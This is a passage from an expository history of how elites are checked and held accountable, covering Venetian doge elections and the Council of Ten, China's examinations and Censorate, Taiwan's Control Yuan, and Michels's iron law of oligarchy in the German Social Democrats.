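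Short terms also narrowed the knowledge gap between officials and their judges. A noble who judged a governor might have been a governor himself, in which case he knew what the job involved and which excuses were plausible. But he also knew that the governor might one day judge him, which gave him a reason to be lenient.

### Choosing a doge by lot and by vote

From 1268 the nobles chose each doge in ten rounds. A lottery repeatedly cut a committee down, and the men left in it elected a larger one:

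| Round | Method | Result | Votes each man needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 men | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | Election by the 9 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Election by the 12 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Election by the 9 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Election by the 11 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Election by the 41 | The doge | 25 of 41 |

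Only members aged thirty or over took part, and no committee could include two men from the same family. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, note that because of the lot, candidates could not know in advance who would sit on the final committee, and so whom to bribe. Officials also kept the electors shut away during the process, according to Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*.

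The large majorities required stopped the smaller factions from combining to shut out the largest. Suppose a committee of nine needs seven votes to decide and is split into factions of four, three and two. The two smaller factions have only five votes together, so they must deal with the largest, which also needs at least one of them. A majority as large as 25 of 41 can also prevent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as long as the voters' preferences are not too scattered (Coggins and Perali, *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, 1998).

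Mowbray and Gollmann worked out the odds for a council divided into two factions whose members never change sides. A faction with 40 per cent of the members always loses a simple majority vote, but under the Venetian rules it wins about a third of the time if the council is large. So a man who has bribed 60 per cent of the council still loses about a third of the time. The outcome depends almost entirely on the nine men drawn in round 2. If seven of them belong to one faction, they can fill the next committee with their friends, and no later lottery can undo it. Otherwise the two sides have to bargain. A faction with 60 per cent of the council has about a 23 per cent chance of getting at least seven of the nine.

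In an earlier version of the same paper, from 2018, Molinari compared this with a direct vote that requires a large majority. In such a vote, bribing a few voters can give a faction with no influence the power to block the result. With a lottery, each bribe improves the odds only a little, so bribery is less tempting. Molinari also showed that in a simpler system, with one lottery and one vote, a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the council.

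The man who drew the lots could still cheat. In 1328 Venice gave the job to a boy, the first one the youngest ducal councillor saw after praying in St Mark's on election day. Everybody knew when and where he would choose, so a faction could have trained a boy and put him in the right place.

Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven came from their predecessor's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards. The change had begun in the eleventh century, when doges lost the right to name a co-ruler, but the 1268 election rules probably helped to sustain it. The rules did little to spread the office beyond the old nobility, since 70 of the 75 came from families with a seat in 1297. The nobles also tended to choose old men, and doges elected under the rules served about seven years on average, down from eleven. *Long Live the King?* (Smith, Crowley and Lequizamon, 2018) studies death as an informal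 term limit, which a powerful ruler cannot repeal.

### Faliero and Foscari

Marino Faliero, a respected commander and diplomat of about seventy, became doge in 1354. Genoa destroyed a Venetian fleet within months, and commoners blamed the nobles. Later chroniclers claimed that Faliero was furious because a young noble who had insulted his wife was punished lightly, though that seems too small a reason for a coup. He joined a plot with shipowners and craftsmen who had their own grudges. In April 1355 they planned to raise a false alarm that the Genoese were coming, kill the nobles who ran to St Mark's Square, and proclaim Faliero prince.

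Some of the plotters warned nobles they knew. The Council of Ten, a security committee set up after the rising of 1310, seized the ringleaders and hanged them from the palace. It then called in twenty more nobles to help judge the doge, and on 17 April an executioner beheaded him on the palace stairs. In the hall of doges' portraits, a painted black cloth still fills his place. His judges needed no special knowledge to decide that he was plotting to murder them, and every noble family had an interest in stopping him.

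Francesco Foscari's case was harder to judge. He was an outsider in the election of 1423, but he went from 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth and won. His rivals claimed that his supporters had voted for a hopeless candidate to make Foscari look like a safe compromise, then switched to him together. He was doge for 34 years, longer than anyone else, and led Venice through long and expensive wars with Milan. The Ten tried his only surviving son, Jacopo, several times, first for taking gifts and finally for treasonable contact with foreign rulers. They banished him to Crete, where he died in 1457.

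Foscari stopped attending to business, and in October the Ten told him to resign. He replied that he had offered to do so years earlier and that the councils had made him swear to stay. The Ten threatened to confiscate his property, so he gave way, and he died within days. He was in his eighties and no longer doing the job, which is a fair reason to replace a head of state. But critics then and since have argued that only the Great Council could remove a doge. One of the Ten's leaders also belonged to the Loredan family, whose candidate Foscari had beaten in 1423.

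### Who guarded the Ten

According to Da Mosto's *Consiglio dei Dieci* (1937), the Great Council elected the ten members of the Council of Ten every year. They had to be over forty, could not be related to one another, and had to wait a year, later two, before serving again. Puga and Trefler, however, describe the Ten as neither appointed by the Great Council nor accountable to it. Da Mosto is more convincing on the formal rules, though a small group of families may still have dominated the elections. The doge and his six councillors also sat on the council, bringing it to seventeen members (*The Council of Ten and the Inquisitors of the State*, 2019). At least one state attorney had to attend, and he could suspend the council's decisions and accuse its members.

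Da Mosto calls the presence of the doge and his councillors the best guarantee of the Ten's justice, but also thinks it helped the Ten to take over the government. Both can be true, because those seven men could stop the others from breaking the law but also gained power whenever the Ten did. The attorneys rarely used their right to challenge the Ten's decisions. The Ten had a secret fund that it did not have to account for to anyone, and over time it expanded from dealing with conspiracies into finance, foreign policy and the private lives of nobles.

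Secrecy left some members of the ruling class knowing more than others. In 1622 the Ten had Antonio Foscarini, a former ambassador to England, strangled on a charge of passing secrets to foreign powers. Within a year they discovered that the witnesses had lied, and they publicly admitted their mistake. Like the Athenians after Arginusae, they regretted an execution they could not undo. But everybody in Athens had heard the evidence, whereas most Venetian nobles could not have known that the case against Foscarini was weak.

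The Great Council had one effective check on the Ten, which was its vote to confirm the *zonta*. This group began as the twenty extra judges at Faliero's trial and became a permanent addition to the Ten, later reduced to fifteen. When their seats came up in 1582, the Great Council refused to confirm any of them, and the *zonta* ceased to exist. The nobles did not need to know any secrets to do this, only to feel that too few men were deciding too much. In the reforms that followed, the Senate took over the mint and public money, and the Ten lost the power to alter the Great Council's decrees.

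The next clash began in 1625, when Renier Zeno, then one of the Ten's heads, publicly admonished Doge Giovanni Corner for breaking his oath to benefit his sons and brother-in-law. Two years later one of the sons tried to kill Zeno. The Ten banished the attacker, but when Zeno kept criticising the doge, they banished him too. In 1628 the Great Council had that sentence annulled and appointed correctors to look into the Ten's powers. The reforms were meant to keep the Ten out of government but confirmed their authority to judge political crimes. They also remained the only court for crimes committed by nobles, so Zeno's allies still had reason to fear them.

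By then a smaller body was forming inside the Ten, which in 1539 had chosen three inquisitors to find out who was leaking state secrets. History Walks Venice's *Inquisitori di Stato* dates a second decree, confirming them as permanent, to 1583, a year after the attack on the *zonta*. Two came from the Ten and one from the ducal councillors, and they could pass sentence if all three agreed. Da Mosto (1937), in *Inquisitori di Stato*, describes how their remit spread from leaks to slander against the government and contact between nobles and foreigners. In 1755 they put Casanova in the cells under the palace roof without telling him how long he would be held. In 1761 they arrested Angelo Querini, a state attorney who had challenged them. The Great Council debated their powers the following year and left them largely intact.

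### What everyone else paid

The nobles admitted no commoners to the Great Council, and soon after the closure they shut them out of the best trade routes as well. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. The state also began to auction the use of its armed merchant galleys, which carried silk and spices, and only nobles could bid. Puga and Trefler examined 381 surviving *colleganza* contracts to see how many involved a commoner, meaning someone whose family had no seat in the Great Council from 1261 to 1323:

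| Period | Contracts | Involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The last row covers only 34 contracts and contains a single commoner. Those contracts might also come from notaries with richer clients, but Puga and Trefler found the same drop, from 16 to 3 per cent, in the papers of one notary who worked both before and after 1324. Commoners still traded in bulk goods on less profitable routes, so the figures describe only the most profitable trade.

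Most nobles eventually lost out too. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty men from 17 families owned 38 per cent of all the galley shares. In 1506 one merchant told his son to agree with the other galley operators to push down the price of wool in Valencia, and they then pushed it up in Venice. Poorer nobles could at least vote, and in 1367, on the fifth attempt, they won a law that gave the Great Council a say over every candidate for a government job. Commoners had no such votes. Until 1423 officials presented each new doge to the crowd with the words "This is your Doge, if you like him", but from Foscari's election that year they merely announced the result.

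The Great Council never had much more than two thousand members, in a city of well over 100,000 people. Admirers nonetheless called Venice a mixed constitution, with the doge as the one, the Senate as the few and the Great Council as the many. The Ten and the inquisitors judged commoners as well as nobles, but no outsider reviewed the nobles as a whole, so in Bendor and Swistak's terms they were an oligarchy.

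Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that the limits the nobles placed on one another enforced themselves and helped Venice to prosper. The nobles had good reason to uphold them, since each family wanted protection from the rest. The limits were probably not the only cause of stability, though. The closure of the Great Council brought in men who might have led revolts, and the state later set aside jobs for poor nobles to keep them loyal. Commoners gained something from the peace, since other Italian cities suffered far more from clan wars and coups. But they could not stop the nobles from taking the best trade for themselves, because none of the limits existed to protect commoners.

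In May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the Great Council voted to abolish itself, although it lacked a quorum. Crowds of commoners, who had never had a vote in the council, rioted in support of the republic.

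## Imperial China: examinations and the Censorate

Unlike Venice, where nobles inherited their share in government, China under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties let almost any man compete for office, mainly by writing essays on the Confucian classics. A corps of inspectors called the Censorate watched the men who won office. The emperor ruled over both officials and inspectors, and nobody could lawfully remove him.

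### Three degrees

A boy first sat tests in his own county and prefecture. Passing the last of them made him a *shengyuan*, or licentiate, which exempted him from labour service and from beatings by the local magistrate but did not entitle him to a post. Every three years licentiates competed in the provincial capital for the *juren* degree, which could lead to a minor office. The next spring the *juren* went to Beijing for the metropolitan examination. Those who passed took a palace test that ranked them, and then received the highest degree, *jinshi*. Most senior officials came from this group.

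The historian Benjamin Elman estimates that around 1850 two million candidates took each round of local tests and about 30,000 passed. The provincial examinations produced about 1,500 *juren* and the metropolitan one about 300 *jinshi*. Candidates could retake the examinations for decades, so their chances of eventually passing were better than their chances in a single round.

The court decided in advance how many men could pass and how the places were divided among regions. In 1397 every successful candidate in the metropolitan examination was a southerner. The first Ming emperor suspected favouritism, executed several of the officials involved and held a second examination, in which only northerners passed. From the 1420s the Ming reserved 55% of places for the south, 35% for the north and 10% for a region in between. Provinces and counties had quotas for the lower degrees. The quotas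 kept some able southerners out of government but gave families in every region a reason to support it.

The precautions against fraud dated from the Song dynasty (960–1279). Guards searched the candidates and locked each of them in a small cell to write. Clerks covered the name on every paper, gave it a number and copied it out in red ink. The examiners read only the copy, so they could not recognise a candidate's name or handwriting. An examiner who took a bribe therefore did not know which paper to pass, much as a Venetian who wanted to fix an election did not know whom to bribe. The examiner and the candidate could get round this by agreeing beforehand on certain words to put in the essay. Investigators uncovered such a trick after the Beijing examination of 1858, and the emperor had the chief examiner executed for passing the paper as a favour to a servant.

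The essays were mostly about the Four Books, Confucian texts, as explained by the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi. One of them, the *Great Learning*, teaches that a man who cultivates his own character can put his family in order, then govern a state, and finally bring peace to the world. On this view, the same education gave an official good judgement and made him ashamed to abuse his power. Plato also relied on education, but he wanted to watch how his future guardians faced pain, pleasure and fear, whereas the examiners saw only a red copy of an essay. A dishonest candidate with a good memory could write about integrity as well as anyone. Zhu Xi himself complained that students cared more about passing than about becoming good. But studying the same books did give officials a shared standard, so a young inspector could accuse a minister in terms that both had learned by heart.

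### The emperor's inspectors

An emperor had to judge thousands of officials he had never met, all of whom knew more about their own districts than he did. The first Ming emperor made this harder in 1380, when he executed his chief councillor for allegedly plotting a coup, abolished the office, and threatened death to anyone who proposed restoring it. In one ten-day period late in his reign, 1,660 documents covering 3,391 separate matters reached him for a decision (Hucker 1978, *The Ming Dynasty*).

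The Censorate helped the emperor find out which of his officials were lying. The Ming employed about 110 investigating censors and the Qing 44. Under the Ming, some spent a year at a time touring a province, checking accounts, reviewing prisoners' cases and hearing complaints. The censors reported directly to the emperor, and the heads of the Censorate could not tell them whom to accuse.

Censors were young and held low rank, the seventh of nine, the same as a county magistrate, yet they could impeach a governor. *Heard on the Wind* (Guy 2021) explains that this was deliberate, because men who had risen high might love their position more than their principles. The pandering example also suggests that an official with less to lose has less reason to say what his judge wants to hear. But a young censor still hoped for promotion, which depended on the emperor. Censors also moved in and out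 of ordinary posts, so a censor might later have to work under a man he had accused.

Censors also had a duty to remonstrate, which meant telling the emperor that his policy or conduct was wrong. *Memorials and Essays* (McMullen 2012) describes how Tang officials (618–907) considered the emperor "corrigible", and some posts carried a duty to correct him. For centuries remonstrance and impeachment belonged to different officials. Under the Ming, six Offices of Scrutiny, one for each ministry, could also send a faulty edict back to the emperor for reconsideration before it took effect, though he could still insist on it. In 1723 a Qing emperor merged these offices into the Censorate.

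People who pay or take bribes seldom admit it, so the court sometimes let censors impeach officials on hearsay and left it to investigators to find proof. Guy shows how the Kangxi emperor (reigned 1661–1722) used this rule. In 1679 he complained that censors were repeating rumours to serve private interests and make names for themselves. By 1687 he suspected his most powerful minister, Mingzhu, and announced that he now welcomed hearsay, asking whether anyone who took a bribe had ever been willing to be impeached. Mingzhu objected that hearsay had let factions tear the late Ming court apart, which was true, though he also had a motive for saying so.

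In early 1688 Guo Xiu, a censor who had recently been a district magistrate, accused the director of the Yellow River works of wasting millions. Ten days later he accused Mingzhu of selling appointments and altering the emperor's spoken orders when he wrote them down. He also accused Mingzhu of controlling who became a censor and which cases each censor handled. If this was true, the censors had been reporting to the official they most needed to investigate.

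According to Guy's book *Three Impeachments*, "Censors launched impeachments, but they did not control their impact." The emperor decided how serious a charge was, appointed the investigators, judged their findings and set the penalty. Mingzhu lost his ministry but later got a post in the imperial bodyguard, and the river director had his old job back by 1692.

### Telling the emperor he was wrong

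The first Ming emperor claimed to want frank advice, but in 1394 he ordered scholars to cut 85 passages from the works of Mencius, the Confucian philosopher who was rudest about bad kings. Hucker counts what happened to officials who criticised some of his successors:

| When | What they objected to | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1519 | The emperor's wasteful military outing | 33 in prison, 107 prostrate outside the palace for five days, 146 flogged, 11 dead |
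| 1520s | His successor's ruling in a dispute over court ritual | 134 in prison, others flogged or exiled, at least 19 dead |
| 1620s | The power of the eunuch Wei Zhongxian | More than 700 on a blacklist, many of them killed |

Individual critics sometimes survived. By the 1560s the Jiajing emperor had been withdrawn from government for some twenty years and was looking for an elixir of immortality. In the winter of 1565–66 Hai Rui, a junior official in the Ministry of Revenue who had never passed the highest examination, sent him a memorial criticizing him. Hai wrote that people had long thought the emperor was in the wrong, and that they punned on the name of his reign to say that every household was stripped bare.

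Hucker relates that the emperor was furious and ordered that Hai not be allowed to escape, but his eunuchs replied that Hai had said goodbye to his family and was waiting with his own coffin. Sinica's *This Week in China's History* calls the coffin story likely apocryphal. Hai went to prison under sentence of death, but the emperor never confirmed the sentence, and Hai went free when the emperor died in early 1567. He was promoted to govern the rich region around Suzhou, where he forced great landowners to give back land they had taken. In 1570 an official of the Offices of Scrutiny impeached him for this, and he lost the post.

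The Tianqi emperor (reigned 1620–1627) was more interested in carpentry than in government and left power to Wei Zhongxian, a palace eunuch. Eunuchs carried papers between the emperor and his ministers, and could change instructions on the way. They also ran a secret police that arrested and tortured people without involving the courts. Wei's chief opponents belonged to the Donglin movement, a group of moral reformers named after an academy, and several were censors. In 1624 one of them, Yang Lian, sent the emperor a memorial listing 24 of Wei's crimes. The emperor took Wei's side. The next year the secret police arrested Yang and five other officials, and all six died in custody.

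Some censors joined Wei. The head of the Censorate had accused one of his own inspectors, Cui Chengxiu, of taking bribes on an inspection tour. Cui turned to Wei for protection, helped him draw up lists of enemies, and rose to head the Censorate. Ordinary people resisted more strongly. In Suzhou in 1626, a crowd attacked the agents who had come to arrest a popular retired official. The official still died in prison, and the government beheaded five of the townsmen. Wei fell only when the emperor died in 1627 and his brother took the throne. The new emperor sent Wei into exile, and Wei hanged himself.

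Heshen was a young palace guard when he came to the attention of the Qianlong emperor in 1775. Within about a year he sat on the Grand Council, the emperor's inner cabinet, and his son later married the emperor's favourite daughter. He sold offices and protected officials who paid him. In 1786 a censor, Cao Xibao, attacked Heshen indirectly by accusing his steward of living in a house far too grand for a servant. Someone warned Heshen, the steward altered the house, and investigators found nothing wrong. The emperor punished Cao. In 1790 another official, Yin Zhuangtu, reported that provincial treasuries were short of money. The emperor sent him to inspect them with an escort who gave local officials time to refill them with borrowed silver. Yin had to confess that he was mistaken.

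Qianlong formally abdicated in 1796 but kept power until he died in February 1799. Within days his son, the Jiaqing emperor, had received fresh impeachments from censors and arrested Heshen, who hanged himself on Jiaqing's orders. Popular accounts put Heshen's fortune at more than ten years of state revenue, surely a great exaggeration. Jiaqing also promoted Cao posthumously. The case against Heshen had been strong for years, but it succeeded only after power passed from Qianlong to his son.

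Censors could bring down a minister when the emperor wanted to know about him, but they had no protection when he did not. In Bendor and Swistak's terms the emperor was an autocrat, since he reviewed everyone and a remonstrance could not penalize him. Confucian teaching held that Heaven judged the emperor, showed its displeasure through floods and droughts, and could eventually give the throne to another dynasty. During a drought in 1687, Kangxi invited officials to tell him what was wrong with his government, but he decided which answers to take seriously.

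The historian Lo Jung-pang, whom Hucker quotes, objected that stories of flogged officials and whimsical tyrants give a false picture of the Ming, and Hucker largely agreed. Emperors and officials quarrelled mostly over appointments, ritual and palace spending. Taxes and defence followed routines that an emperor could not easily upset, and in the provinces the censors helped to keep the system working. Most people were ruled by magistrates and governors, so how well this system worked mattered more to them than the emperor's conduct at court.

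### Schools that judge the ruler

Huang Zongxi's father, a Donglin censor, died in prison under Wei Zhongxian. In *Waiting for the Dawn*, which he wrote in the early 1660s after the Ming had fallen, Huang argued that emperors had come to treat the whole empire as their private property. He wanted to bring back the chief councillor and to make the schools the place where people decided what was right and wrong in government.

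Under his plan, the emperor would go to the Imperial College with his ministers once a month and sit among the students. The head of the college, a great scholar equal in standing to the chief councillor, would lecture and say plainly what was wrong with the government. In each district the magistrate would attend a similar meeting twice a month. Local scholars, rather than the court, would choose the head of the district school. They would correct a magistrate's small mistakes on the spot and announce his serious ones to the public by beating a drum. The emperor's sons would also study at the college, learn how people really lived, and get used to some hard work. This was a remedy for the decay of governments that Polybius blamed on heirs who had never known hardship.

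Huang's plan would have made criticism regular, so that it no longer depended on men willing to die for it. At least in the districts, the critics would not have owed their posts to the officials they criticised. But the schools could not dismiss anyone. The drum would have served roughly the same purpose as the radio in Brazil, except that Brazilian listeners could vote against their mayor. The scholars were not impartial judges either, since many came from landowning families, and men from such families had brought down Hai Rui. No emperor tried the plan, and the book had few readers until reformers took it up in the 1890s.

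### Who could pass

A ruling class that anyone can join is less likely to rule only for itself, so it matters how open the examinations were. In *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), the historian Ping-ti Ho used lists of graduates to trace the fathers, grandfathers and great-grandfathers of more than 12,000 *jinshi*. Under the Ming, nearly half of the *jinshi* came from families in which none of the three had held a degree, but under the Qing only about 19 per cent did.

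Part of this fall may reflect gaps in the records. Men whose forebears had risen no higher than licentiate made up less than 3 per cent of Ho's Ming graduates but about 18 per cent of his Qing ones, probably because Ming candidates often did not bother to list such a low degree. Combining these men with those whose forebears held no degree at all avoids the problem. About half of Ming *jinshi* and 37 per cent of Qing ones then came from families without a higher degree or an office, a smaller but still clear decline.

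Elman objected in *A Cultural History of Civil Examinations in Late Imperial China* (2000) that such counts make the system look more open than it was. A graduate whose father and grandfather had no degrees might still have had a rich uncle, or a mother from a family of officials. Candidates also had to memorise the classics and their commentaries, about 400,000 characters in all, which would take a boy nearly six years at 200 a day. Few farmers could spare a son for that long, and women could not sit the examinations at all.

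The figures show new families reaching the top in every generation, as happened in Venice before its Great Council closed, though Elman is right that they do not show peasants becoming ministers. The hope of joining these families seems to have kept many men loyal. The Qing abolished the examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell in the revolution that began in 1911. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia, in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2016), compared 262 prefectures with different quotas for the first degree. In prefectures with larger quotas relative to population, where more men had lost a route to office, people were more likely to join revolutionary groups after 1905 and uprisings were more common in 1911. Students returning from Japan with new ideas also played a part, so the end of the examinations was one cause among several. The study measures loyalty, and a government can keep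 ambitious men loyal while ruling everyone else badly.

### The Control Yuan and "political meritocracy"

Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary leader, wanted the republic to keep the examinations and the Censorate as separate branches of government, one for examination and one for control. Both branches survive in Taiwan. The Control Yuan can impeach officials, audit government agencies and take up complaints from the public. The president appoints its 29 members for six-year terms with the legislature's consent, so no single ruler can choose them all, but either the president or the legislature can leave seats empty.

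The Control Yuan stopped working after its members' terms ran out in January 2005 and the legislature would not act on the president's nominees. Taiwan's Constitutional Court held in *J.Y. Interpretation No. 632* (2007) that it was unconstitutional for the president or the legislature to stop the Control Yuan from working by failing to act. The members' terms ran out again on 31 July 2026, when the opposition controlled the legislature. In a dispute over the following month's asset declarations, the two opposition parties accused the Control Yuan of no longer publishing what officials owned, and the Control Yuan blamed its lack of members (Lin, Chen and Chin, 2026, *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan*).

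On 29 September the legislature voted down all 27 of President Lai's nominees, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026). Since the legislators did vote this time, the ruling against inaction may not cover them. The court was also in a poor position to help, because the legislature had set a quorum of ten judges when only eight were sitting, according to *The Cost of Government Deadlock*, an analysis from USALI, a law institute at New York University. Lai's own party has long wanted to abolish the Control Yuan, but the Taipei Times reports that the party believes the body stands until the constitution is amended.

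The political theorist Daniel Bell defends the examination side of this tradition in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that voters often know too little to choose national leaders well and tend to neglect people who have no vote, such as future generations. He would keep elections for local government, where people know the candidates and the issues. He would select higher leaders by examination, then by their results over decades in lower posts and their colleagues' judgment of their character. Bell calls this political meritocracy and presents it as an ideal that China has only partly achieved. He names corruption, rigidity and doubtful legitimacy as its main dangers.

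The evidence that China promotes officials on results is mixed. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) studied rankings in the Communist Party's Central Committee and found that ties to powerful leaders helped, but found no sign that growth did. Even if every promotion were based on merit, that would show only that the system picks able people, who can still be corrupt, as Heshen was.

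Bell recommends moral education, higher salaries and independent supervisors to curb corruption. The Qing gave its officials a moral education and, from the 1720s, large salary supplements called "silver to nourish honesty". But the emperor could dismiss any of its supervisors, and the Communist Party's discipline bodies also answer to the party's leaders.

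## The German Social Democrats and the iron law of oligarchy

The members of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) could vote their leaders out, which no Chinese official could do to an emperor. Before the First World War it was the largest socialist party in the world, and its membership grew from 384,000 in 1906 to more than a million in 1914. Local branches elected delegates to a yearly congress, which decided policy and chose the executive. The party also demanded equal voting rights in Prussia, the largest German state, where the electoral law gave the votes of the rich far more weight than those of the poor.

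The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the SPD from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In 1911 he published a book on how parties work, translated into English as *Political Parties* (1915). He chose the SPD as his main case because it seemed an unlikely place to find rule by a few. Conservative parties had never objected to such rule, so finding it in them would prove little. If it also arose in a party whose rules put the members in charge, organisation itself was probably the cause.

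Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), explains that Michels also focused on the SPD because he shared the Marxist view that it was the most advanced socialist party and that the others would develop in the same way. He therefore paid less attention to the others. His own experience of the SPD was unusual because he was active in Marburg, a small university town where many members were craftsmen, and the printers among them tended to defer to educated men like him.

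### From delegate to leader

Michels began with a fact socialists accepted, that a worker alone is helpless against an employer and so workers have to organise. But ten thousand people cannot meet often enough to run anything, so they have to delegate. At first they control their delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a negotiator needed written authority signed by every member to talk to employers. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that everyone would learn bookkeeping and could take over the job. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot or in turn, as Athens chose most of its officials.

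Any member can serve as a delegate while the work is simple. Negotiating complicated wage agreements or debating taxes in parliament takes skill, and delegates gain more of it by doing the job. The SPD opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train officials. Of 141 students whom Michels counted, 52 already worked for the movement and 49 found jobs in it when they finished. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and he noted that such people were apt to resent having to do so. He thought the schools were unintentionally creating a caste of officers.

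The number of paid officials in the socialist trade unions rose from 269 in 1900 to 2,867 in 1914, while membership grew less than fourfold. These officials knew things the members did not, and they controlled the newspapers and the money. They could travel at the organisation's expense to put their case, while their critics had to be at work the next morning. Deputies also learned in parliament how to word a motion, when to propose it and how to make a simple question sound obscure.

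Most members left the leaders to run the party. Michels estimated that only a tenth to a thirtieth of a party's voters joined it, and that far fewer went to meetings. The SPD's share was higher, with almost one member for every four voters in 1912. The members were grateful to leaders who had gone to prison for the cause, and they distrusted newcomers. In some places, local leaders agreed to take turns as delegates to the party congress, and one of them would propose whoever was next. The members rarely objected and often failed to notice.

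By this stage the members can still dismiss a leader, but they are afraid to because they have nobody to replace him. A leader can take advantage of this by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after the party's members disagreed with them about a general strike. Voters re-elected 21 of them, and the election they had forced left them in a stronger position.

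Finally, the leaders come to want different things than the members do. A former metalworker who edits a party newspaper no longer lives like a metalworker, and he will lose his living if the government bans the party. Michels argued that such a man will put the organisation's survival first, even if he still believes in revolution, and that the party, which began as a means to socialism, will become an end in itself. Michels did not think the leaders were corrupt. He summed up the process in the words "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

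### The quarrel over the mass strike

In January 1905 about 200,000 coal miners in the Ruhr went on strike against the wishes of their union leaders. The strike, and the revolution that broke out in Russia the same month, led German socialists to ask whether they should use a mass strike as a political weapon. The trade union congress rejected the idea in May. In September the SPD's congress at Jena approved it by 287 votes to 14, as a defence if the government attacked the right to vote or to form unions.

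In February 1906 the party executive secretly agreed with the union leaders not to promote a mass strike and to try to prevent one. The terms leaked that summer. The Mannheim congress in September could have punished the executive for going back on the Jena congress's decision, but instead it voted 386 to 5 that the party and union leaderships must consult each other on any action that affected both. In practice this gave the unions a veto.

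All this fits Michels's account well. The union leaders had full strike funds and many salaried staff to protect, and the delegates who approved the Mannheim agreement included a great many officials. But the union leaders were right that the government could use a failed strike as an excuse to break the unions. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, made a similar point in a letter to him in February 1909, writing that a good many strikes had set the workers' movement back by years or even decades. The unions had over four times as many members as the party, and most had joined for better wages. Nobody asked these members about a mass strike, so we cannot tell from the quarrel whether their leaders were defying or representing them.

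Michels's treatment of the Ruhr strike is less convincing. The miners seem to have acted against their leaders, but he explained the strike as a misunderstanding. He said the leaders had threatened the coal owners with a strike for months, so the miners naturally thought they had approval. He may be right. But if he takes obedience to show that leaders are in control and explains disobedience as a misreading of orders, no strike could be evidence against his theory.

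### Why the usual remedies fail

The socialists of the time had several ideas for keeping leaders in check, but Michels thought none of them would work. One was the referendum, in which members vote directly on a question. The SPD wanted referendums for the whole country but seldom held them among its own members. Michels argued that where socialist parties had tried them, few people voted, because most lacked the time and the knowledge. The leaders also wrote the question and interpreted the answer. He pointed out that Napoleon III had used popular votes to make his dictatorship look democratic.

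Another remedy was to make leaders live like workers, as the Paris Commune did by paying its officials a workman's wage. Michels accepted that a shared way of life creates sympathy between leaders and followers, but he thought it could also make people easier to rule. His example was the Jesuits of Paraguay, who dressed and lived like the people on their missions. The people felt at one with the Jesuits even though, in his view, the Jesuits were exploiting them.

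Syndicalists, who were strongest in France and Italy, wanted workers to abandon parliaments and fight through their unions, mainly by strikes. This would have got rid of the deputies, but Michels pointed out that a strike needs secret planning and quick decisions, so it gives its leaders even more power. Many French syndicalists said openly that an active minority had to lead the passive majority. Michels had been sympathetic to the syndicalists, which makes his criticism more persuasive. He was less fair to referendums, since he had seen them only in organisations where the leaders faced no organised opposition.

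### Mosca and Pareto

Two other writers in Italy, where Michels settled, had already argued that a few always rule. One of them, Gaetano Mosca, held that every society has a ruling class because a minority can organise and a majority cannot. A hundred men acting together will beat a thousand who do not agree, since each of the thousand has to face the hundred alone. Michels borrowed from him, but the SPD was a majority that had organised, or was trying to. By Mosca's reasoning, organising should have helped the workers. Michels replied that it helps them against their employers but also gives them new rulers of their own.

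Vilfredo Pareto was more interested in how ruling groups fall. He thought that an elite grows soft or stops admitting able people, and that a more vigorous elite then pushes it aside, often claiming to act for the masses. He called this the circulation of elites, and thought the socialist leaders were simply the next elite on its way up. Pareto allowed that an old elite sometimes merges with a new one, but Drochon shows that Michels thought this usually happened, with the old elite steadily absorbing the newcomers.

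Venice's history supports Michels's view that old elites absorb newcomers, since its old families let dozens of new ones into the Great Council before they closed it. The SPD's history supports it too. Friedrich Ebert, who trained as a saddler and became a party official, was Germany's president from 1919 until he died in 1925, and most of the Kaiser's generals, judges and civil servants kept their jobs under him. But absorption can still benefit the ruled. German workers got the eight-hour day and equal votes in the revolution that brought Ebert to power.

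### August 1914

The most famous evidence for Michels came three years after his book, on 4 August 1914, when the SPD's deputies voted for the loans that paid for the war, to the shock of socialists abroad. The socialist Wilhelm Liebknecht had greeted the new German Empire in 1871 with the words that Steenson uses as his title, *Not One Man! Not One Penny!* The deputies had made their decision at a private meeting the day before the vote, by 78 votes to 14, and the 14 went along with the rest. The executive had already sent Ebert and a colleague to Zurich with party funds in case the government banned the party.

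In a chapter on the war added for the English edition, Michels argued that the party could not resist the state because it had come to care most about its own survival. The trip to Zurich shows that the leaders did fear for the organisation. They also had other motives, above all the belief that Russia was the aggressor, which many of their voters shared. As with the mass strike, the vote shows that the leaders abandoned the party's programme, but not that they acted against its members.

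Opponents of the war were eventually able to punish the SPD's leaders. In December 1914 Liebknecht's son Karl was the only deputy to vote against the next war loan. In 1917 the opponents formed the Independent Social Democrats, which won about 18 per cent of the vote in the 1920 election to the SPD's 22. The SPD's leaders had kept control of the party but lost nearly half of its supporters. Michels underrated this check in 1911, when unhappy socialists had no other socialist party to join.

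### Printers, wikis and union locals

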